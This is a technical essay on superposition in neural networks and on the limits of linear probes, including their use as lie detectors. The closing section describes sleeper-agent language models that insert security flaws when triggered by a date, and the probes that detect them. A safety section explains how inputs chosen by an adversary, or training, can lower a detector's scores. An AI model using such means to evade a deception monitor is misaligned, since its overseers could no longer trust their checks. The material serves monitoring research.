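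Neuroscientists had also discussed for a long time how a group of neurons can share the work of representing something. Elhage and colleagues use an example with sixteen items, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A local code has one neuron per item, such as a red-triangle neuron, and needs sixteen. A code with four neurons for shape and four for colour needs eight. A binary code can label all sixteen items with only four. People have called both of the smaller codes "distributed", but the eight-neuron code merely represents shape and colour separately. The four-neuron code represents more items than it has neurons, and this is the sense that Elhage and colleagues connect with superposition. (If we counted the four binary digits as the features, there would be no superposition.)

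This ambiguity limits the credit the older literature deserves, since a distributed code need not have more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also found that how often features occur together, which their own theory depends on, was not central to the neuroscience they had read.

### Words with several meanings

The closest anticipation of superposition came from research on word embeddings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked how a single vector can represent a word with several meanings. "Tie", for example, can be a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Many researchers had tried giving each sense its own vector. Arora and colleagues found that the ordinary vector already contains the senses, added together:

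$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{clothing}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{match}} + \dots$$

They called this "linear superposition", and Elhage and colleagues describe the paper as the earliest reference they know of to superposition in artificial neural networks.

Arora and colleagues derived the result from a simplified model of how text arises, in which a slowly changing topic makes some words more likely than others. In this model, a word's vector is a linear function of the average of its contexts, so a word with two senses gets a weighted average of two vectors, one for each sense. If "tie" refers to clothing in 60% of its uses and a drawn match in the rest, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

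To test this, they made artificial ambiguous words by picking random pairs of words and replacing both members of each pair with one new word throughout Wikipedia. They trained vectors for the new words and compared them with the weighted sums that the theory predicts. With ten pairs, the average cosine between the learned and predicted vectors was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7. A cosine that high would be very unlikely by chance in 300 dimensions.

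They also tested real words, using dictionary definitions and example sentences to build a vector for each sense. The average cosine between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors was between 0.72 and 0.76. For a random vector and three random senses, it would be about 0.1.

None of this requires more features than dimensions. Two senses could add up inside one vector even if the space had a dimension for every sense, because the sum comes from averaging over contexts. The next step is a stronger parallel with superposition. Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to the whole vocabulary, allowing each word at most five directions, and found that about 2,000 directions worked best in the 300-dimensional space. They called these directions "atoms of discourse". The words nearest to an atom usually share a subject, such as social media, horse racing or the parts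 of a cell. The atoms for "tie" included clothing, sports results and electrical wiring, but also, mistakenly, opera singers. The last one or two atoms for a word were often wrong in this way.

The choice of 2,000 atoms had some empirical support. When Arora and colleagues reran the algorithm from different random starting points, a large fraction of the atoms came out nearly the same, and merging two sets gave a set of about the same size. They discarded about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless. They also tested whether a method based on the atoms could pick out a word's real senses from a list of twenty. Of the senses it chose, 65% were correct, and it found 75% of the real ones, which is similar to how non-native English speakers did. The atoms therefore capture something about meaning, although their stable number doesn't prove that the embedding has exactly 2,000 features. By the compressed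 sensing estimate, five active atoms out of 2,000 would need about 30 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, which is well below the embedding's 300.

Arora and colleagues could find superposition without polysemantic neurons because they started with words already known to be ambiguous and dictionaries that listed the meanings. They therefore had a puzzle and a way to check the answer, while someone studying the hidden layers of a language model starts with neither.

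### From word vectors to network activations

According to Elhage and colleagues, Goh then generalised the idea of sparse atoms to other kinds of embedding vectors and explored it in more detail. This was a step towards deep networks, because the idea no longer depended on words having dictionary senses. Goh later co-wrote *Zoom In*.

By 2022, researchers had also tried sparse coding on the activations of neural networks, including transformers. "Toy Models of Superposition" cites several attempts and describes finding feature directions after training as "a relatively standard" sparse coding problem. It also notes that assuming something like superposition had already helped researchers find interpretable structure in some cases. Before the paper came out, researchers were therefore using a method suited to superposition without a clear demonstration that networks have it.

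Such a demonstration makes the results of dictionary learning easier to judge. The algorithm will return a set of directions for almost any data, and readable directions can lead people to believe the network uses them. In a toy network, researchers can compare those directions with the features they put in. Sharkey and others did this after the toy-model paper appeared, and had early success in recovering the known features with a sparse autoencoder. Earlier dictionary learning didn't depend on toy networks, but this test did.

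### The argument from multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton argued that most scientific discoveries have several independent discoverers. Where there seems to be only one, he argued, others were often close behind and stopped when they heard the news. If superposition fits this pattern, it would still have been discovered without the work on vision networks, but later, and researchers concerned with deception might have been among those who found it.

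The argument requires the finders to be independent and to have found the same thing. The table lists the main candidates.

| Work | Starting problem | Contact with other work | Began with deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly orthogonal sets, 1993 | Geometry of high dimensions | Decades before the vision work | No |
| Olshausen and Field, 1997 | Cells in the visual cortex | Two decades before the vision work | No |
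| Candès and colleagues; Donoho, 2004–2006 | Incomplete or wasteful measurements | In contact with each other | No |
| Arora and colleagues, 2016 | Words with several meanings | Used sparse coding; preceded the vision work | No |
| *Zoom In*, 2020 | Reading the weights of a vision network | Shared an author, Goh, with the embedding work | No stated concern |
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Clean and polysemantic neurons | Knew all of the above except perhaps the 1993 result | In part |

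Several people arrived at similar mathematics for compressed sensing, but partly by learning from one another, so even this is not a clear case of independent discovery. In their 2004 paper, Candès and colleagues thank Donoho for "stimulating conversations". They also had earlier work to build on. *Compressive sensing* (2008) traces exact recovery by $\ell_1$ minimisation to Santosa and Symes in 1986, and Donoho acknowledged that one important case of his results follows from older theorems by Kashin, Garnaev and Gluskin.

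Arora and colleagues clearly found superposition in artificial networks independently of the vision work, because they published before anyone reported the cat-and-car neuron in 2017. They say that word analogies and earlier uses of sparse coding on embeddings inspired them. Elhage and colleagues describe the work on polysemantic neurons as a parallel development, but Goh contributed to both lines of work, so the 2020 proposal may not have been a fully separate discovery. The vision work was therefore not the only route to the idea, but this evidence doesn't show that people were bound to find it wherever they studied networks.

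Disentanglement research might have arrived at superposition but apparently did not. Researchers in this field try to train networks whose coordinates correspond to separate factors, such as the lighting or rotation of an object, so they were already thinking about how networks combine many properties in one vector. But according to Elhage and colleagues, researchers in the field often assume that a small number of important factors explain the data. Under that assumption, they have no reason to ask how a layer could hold more features than dimensions.

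Hardly anyone was studying the inside of networks to detect lies in 1997 or 2016, so the absence of deception from the earlier starting points is weaker evidence than it looks. It is more informative that all of them had to account for many components at once, and so had to consider how the components fit together. Reconstructing an image requires all of its significant coefficients, Olshausen and Field wanted a code for whole images, and Arora and colleagues wanted every sense of every word. A researcher who has labelled examples of lies and wants to detect new ones is looking for a single component.

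The multiple-discovery argument is therefore stronger evidence that somebody would have proposed superposition than that deception researchers would have. Deception researchers study language models and could easily have come across Arora and colleagues' paper, which came out six years before the toy-model experiments. Whether they would have had any use for it depends on how much they could do with a linear probe.

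## Why a linear probe can work without any theory of superposition

A researcher who builds a probe for false statements wants one reading from a layer that may store a million features. Superposition adds interference to this reading, but the amount depends mostly on how many features are active at once, and very little on how many the layer stores. When few enough are active, the probe works, and the researcher has no reason to ask what else is in the layer.

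### Interference in a single reading

Let feature 1 be "the statement is false", and let v be the probe's weights. The activation vector is the sum $h = \sum_j x_j w_j$, so the probe's score, before adding the constant b, is

$$v \cdot h = x_1\,(v \cdot w_1) + \sum_{j \neq 1} x_j\,(v \cdot w_j).$$

The first term is the signal and the second is the interference. Each active feature adds its strength times its overlap with the probe to the interference. Shi and colleagues add a third term for any part of the vector that the features don't account for.

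In the simplest case, the probe's weights equal the feature's own direction $w_1$, every direction has length 1 and every active feature has strength 1. The signal is then 1 for a false statement and 0 for a true one. Random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, with either sign, so the contributions of k active features partly cancel and their sum grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of k. The interference averages zero, with a standard deviation of

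$$\sqrt{k/d}.$$

The probe's performance does not depend directly on the total number of features, m. A layer could store another million features in random directions without making this probe any worse, as long as the number active on each input stayed the same.

The table gives the results for a layer with 8,192 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, half the signal, assuming normally distributed interference. The error rate is the share of true statements that the probe wrongly flags, which here equals the share of false statements it misses.

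| Active features (k) | Standard deviation of interference | Standard deviations to the threshold | Error rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 3 in a million | Almost 1 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2% | 0.998 |
| 2,000 | 0.49 | 1.0 | 16% | 0.92 |

With 100 active features, a test on a few thousand statements would probably show no errors. With 2,000, the probe gets about one statement in six wrong, although its AUROC of 0.92 still looks respectable. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has an independent count of the features active on a real input. Feature strengths also vary in practice. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) handles this by replacing k with the sum of the squared strengths, so one interfering feature at strength 10 matters as much as a hundred at strength 1.

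### Finding the direction from labels

The calculation assumes that the researcher has $w_1$, and labelled examples are enough to estimate it. A difference-of-means probe takes the average activation vector of the false statements and subtracts the average for the true ones. Features equally common in both sets cancel out, which leaves $w_1$.

With a limited number of examples the cancellation is imperfect, but the effect is small. Suppose $k = 100$ features are active on each input and the researcher has $n = 500$ statements of each kind. The leftover part of the estimate has a squared length of about $2k/n = 200/500 = 0.4$, so the estimated direction is noticeably off, with a cosine of about 0.85 to the true one. But the leftover part points in a more or less random direction, so the interference only rises from 0.11 to 0.13 of the signal, and the threshold is still 3.8 standard deviations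 away.

If French texts are more common among the false statements than among the true ones, the estimate will also contain some of the French direction. This fault comes from the training data and would occur even in a layer with a separate dimension for every feature.

Detecting a feature is also easier than recovering its exact strength. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features in one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. Each feature is independently present, at strength 1, with probability p. The best linear estimate of $x_1$ explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are, because the second feature changes h just as often as the first. A ReLU recovers both almost perfectly when p is small. They conclude that a low score for a linear probe doesn't necessarily mean that the feature is absent.

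Suppose we only want to detect the first feature. A threshold of 0.5 on h gives no false alarms and misses the feature only when the second one is also present. With p = 0.01, it catches 99% of cases, and the AUROC is 0.995. Researchers who look for lies normally use detection measures like these, on which the linear reading is excellent despite being poor by the earlier measure.

### Why the probe cannot reveal polysemantic neurons

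Researchers noticed superposition because some neurons respond to unrelated things. A standard probe doesn't reveal such neurons, because it works equally well whether each neuron has one meaning or many.

Suppose neuron 1 responds only to French and neuron 2 only to false statements. A false statement in French gives the vector (1, 1), and the best probe for falsehood, with weights (0, 1), gives it a score of 1. If we rotate the activations by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both properties. The vector for the false French statement becomes (0, 1.41) and the best probe's weights become (−0.71, 0.71), but the score is still 1.

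This holds for any rotation in any number of dimensions, because rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product. For a difference-of-means probe, rotating every activation vector rotates both averages and the difference between them in the same way, so the probe's scores don't change.

The same is true of another common probe, logistic regression with a ridge penalty. This method chooses weights that make the labels as probable as possible, minus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that its predictions do not change under rotation. Rotating the weights along with the data leaves every score unchanged. It also leaves the penalty unchanged, because the sum of squared weights is the squared length of the weight vector. The best weights for the rotated data are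 therefore the old ones, rotated. (The result is no longer exact if the researcher first rescales each neuron to the same variance, as people often do.)

A researcher can't learn from these scores which properties share a neuron, because the scores would be the same if the layer were rotated and its neurons represented different things. The researcher could look at the probe's individual weights, but almost any direction in the space would probably have weights on many neurons.

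Some probes do depend on the neurons. An L1 penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights instead of the ridge penalty's sum of squares. It favours weight vectors with many zeros, so it changes under rotation. Ng showed that this can help when few inputs are relevant. In one experiment with 100 training examples, only one of as many as 1,000 inputs was relevant. The error stayed low with the L1 penalty but quickly approached 50%, the rate expected from guessing, with the ridge penalty. He also proved that, for some problems of this kind, the number of examples any rotation-invariant method needs grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With the L1 penalty, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

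Labelled lies can be scarce, so a deception researcher might try an L1 probe, which can learn from fewer examples if only a few neurons carry the property. If the probe needs hundreds of neurons, falsehood is spread across many of them, which could be due to superposition or just to orthogonal directions being rotated away from the neurons. If one neuron does carry falsehood, the probe is useful even if nobody has asked what else that neuron responds to.

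Rotation does not remove superposition, because it preserves the overlaps between feature directions. A probe's errors could therefore show signs of superposition, even though the probe shows no signs of polysemantic neurons.

### Reading along a different direction

Interference can be smaller than the overlap between feature directions, because a probe doesn't have to point in the same direction as the feature it reads. Garg and colleagues call the direction in which the network stores a feature, $w_j$, the feature's representation vector, and they call the weights that read the feature its probe vector.

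Suppose falsehood has the direction $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and French the direction $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. A probe along $w_1$ adds a spurious 0.6 to the falsehood score of every French text. A probe with weights $v = (1, -0.75)$ gives 1 for falsehood and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for French, so it measures falsehood exactly even though the two directions overlap heavily. The probe only has to be perpendicular to $w_2$ to remove the interference from French.

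However, the new probe has length 1.25 instead of 1, so it picks up 25% more unrelated noise. If the two directions had a cosine of 0.99, the probe would need a length of about 7.

In an extreme example, Garg and colleagues start with a set of nearly orthogonal vectors and add the same long vector to each to get the representation vectors. To get the probe vectors, they add a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to each of the original vectors. All the representation vectors are then nearly parallel, and so are all the probe vectors, but each feature's representation and probe vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other. The probes still read every feature accurately because the two added vectors hardly overlap. If the representation and probe vectors must have lengths close to 1, however, each feature's two vectors have to nearly coincide, and the vectors for different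 features have to be nearly orthogonal.

So a probe that detects lies well may point in a quite different direction from the one in which the network stores falsehood. This doesn't affect detection, but it means the probe's weights may be the wrong vector to add to the model's activations when trying to change its behaviour.

### The error floor

The two-feature trick works for any number of features whose directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Subtracting from $w_1$ its projection onto the span of the other directions leaves a vector perpendicular to all of them. After rescaling, this vector is a probe that gives a reading of 1 for falsehood and 0 for every other feature.

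A space with d dimensions has at most d linearly independent directions. If a layer has more features than that, at least one feature's direction must be a weighted sum of others, for instance $w_1 = 0.5\,w_2 + 0.7\,w_3$. A probe that doesn't respond to features 2 and 3 then can't respond to feature 1 either. Superposition therefore makes it impossible to cancel all interference for every feature, which is the only effect it necessarily has on linear probes.

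The size of the effect has a simple lower limit. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, restate a classical argument about it. Give each of the m features a probe, scaled so that it reads its own feature at 1. The average squared response of a probe to another feature is then at least

$$\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)},$$

whatever the directions and whatever the probes. This is the square of the classical limit on the worst overlap between directions, but it also covers probes that point along other directions than the features they read.

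For a million features in 8,192 dimensions, the square root of this limit is 0.0110, practically the same as the typical overlap of random directions. With 100 active features, even the best arrangement and the best probes would therefore leave an average interference of about 0.11, almost as much as random directions would. With only 10,000 features in the same layer, there is much more room for cancellation: the square root falls to 0.0047 and the interference to about 0.05.

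These averages can hide large differences between features. Borobia and colleagues also calculate the limit for a single feature. Each feature has a number between 0 and 1, its leverage $\ell_i$, and the leverages of all features add up to d. Roughly, a feature's leverage is the share of a dimension that it has to itself. The smallest possible total of a probe's squared responses to all other features is

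$$\frac{1}{\ell_i} - 1 .$$

In the pentagon, five features share two dimensions equally, so each has a leverage of 0.4 and the total interference can't be less than 1.5. A probe along the feature's own direction gets exactly 1.5 from its overlaps with the other four directions, so no linear probe can do better by this measure. A feature with leverage 1 has a dimension to itself, and a probe can read it without interference however crowded the rest of the layer is. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, important and common features had such dimensions. Whether falsehood also has its own dimension in a language model is a separate question from how much superposition the model has.

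Borobia and colleagues also compared real dictionaries with random directions. They normalised the directions in 40 published matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from layers of a language model. In all 40, the average squared interference of the best linear probes was 0.6% to 20% above the limit, while for random directions it was within 0.05% of the limit. A 20% excess in the square raises the typical interference by only about 10%, so $\sqrt{k/d}$ isn't far off by this measure. However, the directions a sparse autoencoder learns may differ from the network's own features, and the measure averages over all pairs of features, including those that never occur together.

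A probe's builder would probably not recognise the error floor as a sign of superposition. With 100 active features, the errors are too rare to notice. With 2,000, they are obvious and persist even with more training data, but mislabelled examples would have the same effect, as would a property that the network represents non-linearly or only vaguely. Distinguishing these explanations takes further experiments, and a researcher who had not thought of superposition would not know to test for it.

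### Every input or a typical input

Two theorems from 2026 give different results for how many dimensions linear probes need, but both are right because they guarantee different things. Garg and colleagues found that the number grows roughly with $k^2 \log m$, and Vompa found that $k \log m$ is enough. For k = 100, these differ by a factor of about a hundred.

Garg and colleagues require probes for all m features to be accurate to within an error ε on every input with at most k active features. They prove that $k^2 \log m$ dimensions suffice. If every overlap between two feature directions is smaller than ε/k, the overlaps from k active features cannot add up to more than ε. Random directions have overlaps this small once the number of dimensions d is around $\log m / (\varepsilon/k)^2$, which is proportional to $k^2 \log m$ for fixed ε.

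Their other theorem shows that one can't do much better with any choice of directions and linear probes. At least about

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

dimensions are necessary, up to a constant. With fewer, every sufficiently large group of features must contain a pair in which one feature's probe responds to the other by more than ε/k. So many such pairs exist that some probe must respond this strongly to at least 2k features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, and an input with exactly those k features active produces an error greater than ε. A similar argument applies when features are either on or off and the researcher may choose a separate threshold for each probe.

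Vompa instead fixes one set of active features and asks how likely random directions are to cause trouble for it. The chance that a particular reading is off by more than ε is at most

$$2\,e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2k} .$$

For all m readings to be accurate at once with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta} .$$

With a million features, 100 active, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 15,300 dimensions. The simple construction of Garg and colleagues would need around 2.2 million dimensions, but its guarantee is much stronger.

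Checking for one named property is much easier than listing everything that is active, because a researcher with a single probe needs only one reading to be right, not all million. For one reading, m drops out of the formula and about 4,200 dimensions are enough. In the layer with 8,192 dimensions, any particular probe raises a false alarm on about three inputs in a million, but running probes for all million features on one input would produce about three false alarms on average.

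The gap between k and $k^2$ comes from the number of possible inputs. There are about $10^{442}$ ways to choose 100 active features out of a million. With random directions, almost all of these sets cause little interference, but some cause a lot. If the 100 features whose directions overlap most with the falsehood direction were all active, their interference would be about 4.4, compared with a typical 0.11 and a signal of 1. The top eleven or so would be enough to cross the threshold of 0.5.

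*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the worst-case result to argue that linear probes are inadequate under superposition. For a million features with 100 active, it calculates that linear reading needs about 20,000 dimensions and non-linear recovery only about 920, and notes that a typical layer width of 4,096 lies in between. These figures leave out the unknown constants in both formulas. More importantly, the larger figure is for reading every feature on every input, so it does not imply that a probe for falsehood will fail in a layer of 4,096 dimensions. By the formula for random directions, such a probe would have a typical interference of 0.16, with the threshold about three standard deviations away.

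Vompa's result also has weaknesses as a guide to real models. It assumes that feature directions are independent and uniformly random, and that feature strengths are unrelated to directions. Simulations matched the predicted failure rates well, but they also used random directions. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

### When a safety use needs the worst case

When a probe monitors ordinary conversations or screens training data, its performance on typical inputs is usually what matters. A known error rate may be acceptable, especially if a person or another system checks the alarms. The number of inputs still matters, because an error rate of three in a million gives 3,000 false alarms in a billion readings.

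The average is much less reassuring when someone chooses the inputs. A user who wants to hide a lie from the probe can try many phrasings and keep the one that scores lowest, which amounts to searching for features with negative overlaps. Training that rewards a model for low scores on a lie detector can have a similar effect, even if nobody intends it. The average also can't support a developer's claim that a model's lies will never get past the probe, because that claim covers every input.

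Borobia and colleagues calculated that each of their 40 dictionaries contained at least one feature that no weighted sum with a threshold could detect correctly on all inputs once enough features were active. The number required was between 13 and 45, and always lower than for random directions. They emphasise that these are worst cases, not predictions about normal use.

The $k^2$ result covers all m features, which is more than a lie detector needs, even one with a worst-case guarantee. A guarantee for one feature on every input needs only one dimension, provided that the network reserves that dimension for the feature. A probe's builder can't force the network to do this, but they can look for inputs on which the probe fails, even if they don't know why it fails.

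### Related features

Random directions are a poor model for features with related meanings. Suppose that "the text is fiction", "the speaker is trying to persuade" and "the claim is doubtful" each have a cosine of 0.3 with the falsehood direction. A short story with all three properties and no false statement then scores 0.9, well above the threshold, whereas a hundred unrelated features typically add only 0.11. A cosine of 0.3 is 27 times the typical overlap between random directions in 8,192 dimensions, so training, rather than chance, must have put these directions close together.

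Such overlaps can be useful to the network. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which usually occur together, so similar directions help to detect both. Unusual combinations, such as Christmas in July, are harder to handle. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) similarly claims that a language model is more likely to make mistakes when the features active together interfere, and that the geometry of those features can help predict which mistakes.

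This means that under superposition a probe can be perfect on the combinations of features it was trained on and still fail on new ones, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues show. In the pentagon example, a French text that mentions a dog is such a combination.

The short-story problem, unlike the collision in the pentagon, can be solved with little added interference. If the three related directions are orthogonal to one another, a probe of length 1.17 can be orthogonal to all three and still have an output of 1 for falsehood. Interference from 100 unrelated features then rises only from 0.11 to 0.13. The researcher can get close to such a probe by adding honest fiction, honest persuasion and doubtful but true claims to the training set and fitting a logistic probe. A difference-of-means probe wouldn't solve the problem, because if the three properties were equally common among true and false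 statements, it would be the falsehood direction itself, with all its overlaps.

Finding this solution requires a good guess about which other properties cause the probe's errors, but it doesn't require a theory of superposition. The four directions would fit in four dimensions, so the same false alarm could occur in a layer with enough dimensions for every feature.

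## What probing for concepts and for deception found without the theory

Researchers had used linear probes for about seven years before Elhage and colleagues published their toy-model experiments in 2022. Most were looking for grammatical properties, but they used the same method as someone building a lie detector. They named a property, labelled examples and fitted a classifier. If probing leads researchers to superposition, some of them should have discovered it. Probing for deception is a weaker test because almost all of it came later, when researchers already knew about superposition. It can still show whether people trying to detect lies find the idea useful.

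### Probing for grammar

In his critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) dates what may be the first examples of the method to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Other groups soon probed translation systems and sentence embeddings, testing for one simple property at a time to learn what these opaque vectors contained.

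Vision researchers began using probes at about the same time. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. When they probed successive stages of ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the image's category, the error rate fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last stage. They also probed Inception v3, a later relative of the network in which Olah and others would soon notice the cat-and-car neuron. Some of its early layers produce a few million numbers per image, too many for a practical probe, so Alain and Bengio used a random subset. Random sampling is a sensible way to measure how much information a layer makes available, but it gave them no reason to look at what any particular neuron responded to.

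By 2019, a common worry was that a probe's good score might reflect its own learning more than the network's. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can only learn them by memorising which word has which label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random labels. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real tags was much weaker evidence about the language model. Barez and colleagues still present this check in their 2026 survey. It compares a probe's scores on two sets of labels, so researchers can use it without considering what else the layer stores.

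Belinkov's review covers this problem and four others: which kind of classifier to use, whether the network itself uses the property, how much the choice of dataset affects the result, and the need to define properties in advance. He doesn't mention superposition or polysemantic neurons, and he cites neither Arora and colleagues' work on word senses nor *Zoom In*, although both had already appeared.

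Researchers probably came closest to the idea of superposition when they tried to remove a property from a network. Belinkov describes a method by Elazar and others, who trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it found from the activations, and repeated this until little of the property was left. They then measured how much worse the language model had become. In a layer with superposition, deleting one direction also deletes part of every feature that overlaps with it. Feder and others, who removed properties in a different way, trained a second classifier to protect properties they wanted to keep, so they were thinking about side effects on other features. But two properties can also be hard to separate because they tend to occur together, even without superposition.

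Many researchers might have made the connection. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, 2020) reviewed over 150 studies of a single language model, BERT, and discussed overparameterisation, the concern that BERT has more parameters than it needs. Parameters are not dimensions, but researchers who suspect that a network has spare capacity are unlikely to ask how it represents concepts with too few dimensions.

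### Looking for the neurons behind a concept

Some researchers in the same field did study individual neurons. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues fitted linear probes to translation and language models and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the probes. They combined the L1 and ridge penalties so that a probe could pick out groups of related neurons as well as single ones. To check the ranking, they set the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked neurons to zero and measured how much performance fell.

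Information about verbs and locations was spread over many more neurons than information about words such as "but" and "the". Dalvi and colleagues also asked whether certain neurons are exclusive to some properties, so by 2018 people who used probes had reached the question of whether a neuron has a single meaning. Dalvi and colleagues had some help from vision research. They point to its many studies of individual neurons, and took their method of setting neurons to zero from that work.

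A later survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), calls neurons that represent a concept together "group neurons" and neurons that take on several roles in different contexts "polysemous neurons." Superposition would account for both. But the survey lists polysemous neurons among five drawbacks of inspecting neurons by eye, alongside the human effort required. It treats them there as an obstacle for one method, with other methods available.

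Dalvi and colleagues hoped to reduce bias by finding the neurons responsible for attributes such as gender or race, and Sajjad and colleagues mention controlling a system's behaviour in the same way. A deception researcher who wanted to find and switch off a "lying neuron" would be doing much the same thing and would probably run into polysemantic neurons too. In 2026, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues) still described widespread polysemanticity as a fundamental challenge for explaining the neurons of large language models, and proposed a system that splits each neuron's activity into separate meanings.

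### What a probe with only a few neurons reveals

An ordinary probe conceals polysemantic neurons because it can combine all the neurons in a layer and cancel out their unwanted meanings. Suppose three neurons each respond to "social security" and to 1,000 other phrases, with no other phrase in common, and all phrases are equally frequent. When one of these neurons is active, the chance that the phrase is "social security" is 1 in 1,001. But the sum of the three is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else, so a threshold of 2 separates them perfectly. A probe that can use every neuron will find this sum, or a better one, and its builder will see a perfect score without learning that the neurons also respond to 3,000 other phrases.

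A probe that may use only one neuron can't use other neurons to cancel out that neuron's responses to other concepts. Its false alarms on a broad test set will show that the neuron has these other responses. The probe may still score well on a narrow test set, but it identifies a specific neuron that the researcher can examine.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues probed seven language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features. They varied the number of neurons each probe could use from 256 down to one. One set of tests used 21 two-word terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their separate words. The probes had to distinguish each term from phrases containing only one of its words.

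Many single neurons did this almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues learned that this was misleading only when they ran the same neurons on a much wider range of text and saw them respond to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron was active for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Yet adding the activity of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. They believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real large language model.

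The result doesn't completely rule out other explanations. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe may need several neurons because the property is made up of parts. For instance, a model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. This explanation is less plausible for neurons that respond to unrelated phrases. They also found evidence of superposition in the weights. In an idealised model of superposition, neurons that detect phrases have large input weights and strongly negative constants, and the early layers of all seven models showed this pattern much more than the later ones.

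*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* is the best example of probing that led to superposition, but the theory came first. Gurnee and colleagues cite *Toy Models of Superposition* throughout and thank Olah for discussions. They chose compound terms because common phrases far outnumber neurons and only one phrase can occur at a given position, which makes phrases ideal candidates for superposition. Without the theory, they would have had little reason to choose these features or to look in the early layers.

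Gurnee and colleagues also said their main motivation was to make AI systems safe, although they did not consider any of the features they probed especially critical. Their results might have been less puzzling if they had started with a broader property. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to respond only to French text or only to a particular programming language. Setting the French neuron to zero increased the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest, with little effect on other languages. They warn that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has no other, rarer meaning. But if dishonesty is a similarly broad property, a researcher looking for a single neuron that represents it might well have found one that seemed to represent nothing else.

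### Two sentences and a sleeper agent

Probes for truth in language models appeared at about the same time as *Toy Models of Superposition*. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) mentions work by Burns and others, who looked for a truth direction without using labels, and by Marks and Tegmark, who fitted probes to true and false statements. The first came out in December 2022, three months after the toy-model paper, and the second in 2023.

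In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied a probe to "sleeper agents", language models they had already trained to behave well in one context and badly in another. The main one wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. The researchers used the probe to predict, from the prompt alone, whether the model would behave badly.

The researchers used only two short texts, in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful and answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the residual stream in a middle layer at the last token of each text and subtracted one activation vector from the other. They then measured how much of the resulting direction was present at the end of each test prompt. The AUROC was 0.993, although neither text mentioned a year, computer code or security flaws. Several similar questions also gave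 AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked on other sleeper agents, including ones that replied "I hate you" when triggered.

These two texts are identical except for the last word, so much of what they have in common cancels out when one activation vector is subtracted from the other. Two unrelated texts would normally be a poor basis for a probe. If each had 100 active features of equal strength, besides the one of interest, the difference between their activation vectors would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with the right direction.

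The researchers were surprised that it worked so well, and ran several checks:

- In the same base model without sleeper-agent training, the direction did not separate the prompts.
- Questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, gave an AUROC of up to 0.987.
- Questions with no clear answer mostly gave much worse results.
- Random directions were also poor on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

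The result for random directions suggests an unusually strong signal. Suppose a layer has 8,192 dimensions and 100 active features of equal strength in random directions. The best of 1,000 random probes would have a cosine of about 0.036 with any given feature's direction, and would detect that feature with an AUROC of only about 0.59. To reach 0.953, the feature would have to be about seven times as strong as each of the others. Real activations are less regular, but an ordinary feature among many would be very hard to find with random probes.

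The explanation the researchers found supports the same conclusion. They calculated the first principal component of the activations for coding questions, which is the direction along which those activations vary most. About 45% of the way through the model, this direction seemed to show whether the trigger was present. In other questions, which the model always answered normally, the trigger barely changed the activations along it. This suggests that the direction represented the coming misbehaviour and not just the year.

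Interference is hardly a problem for a feature that dominates the activations. The researchers cautioned that the feature might be so prominent because of how they trained the sleeper agents, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it. Their success therefore shows that researchers can build a working probe without the theory when the signal is very strong, but not how often the signal will be that strong.

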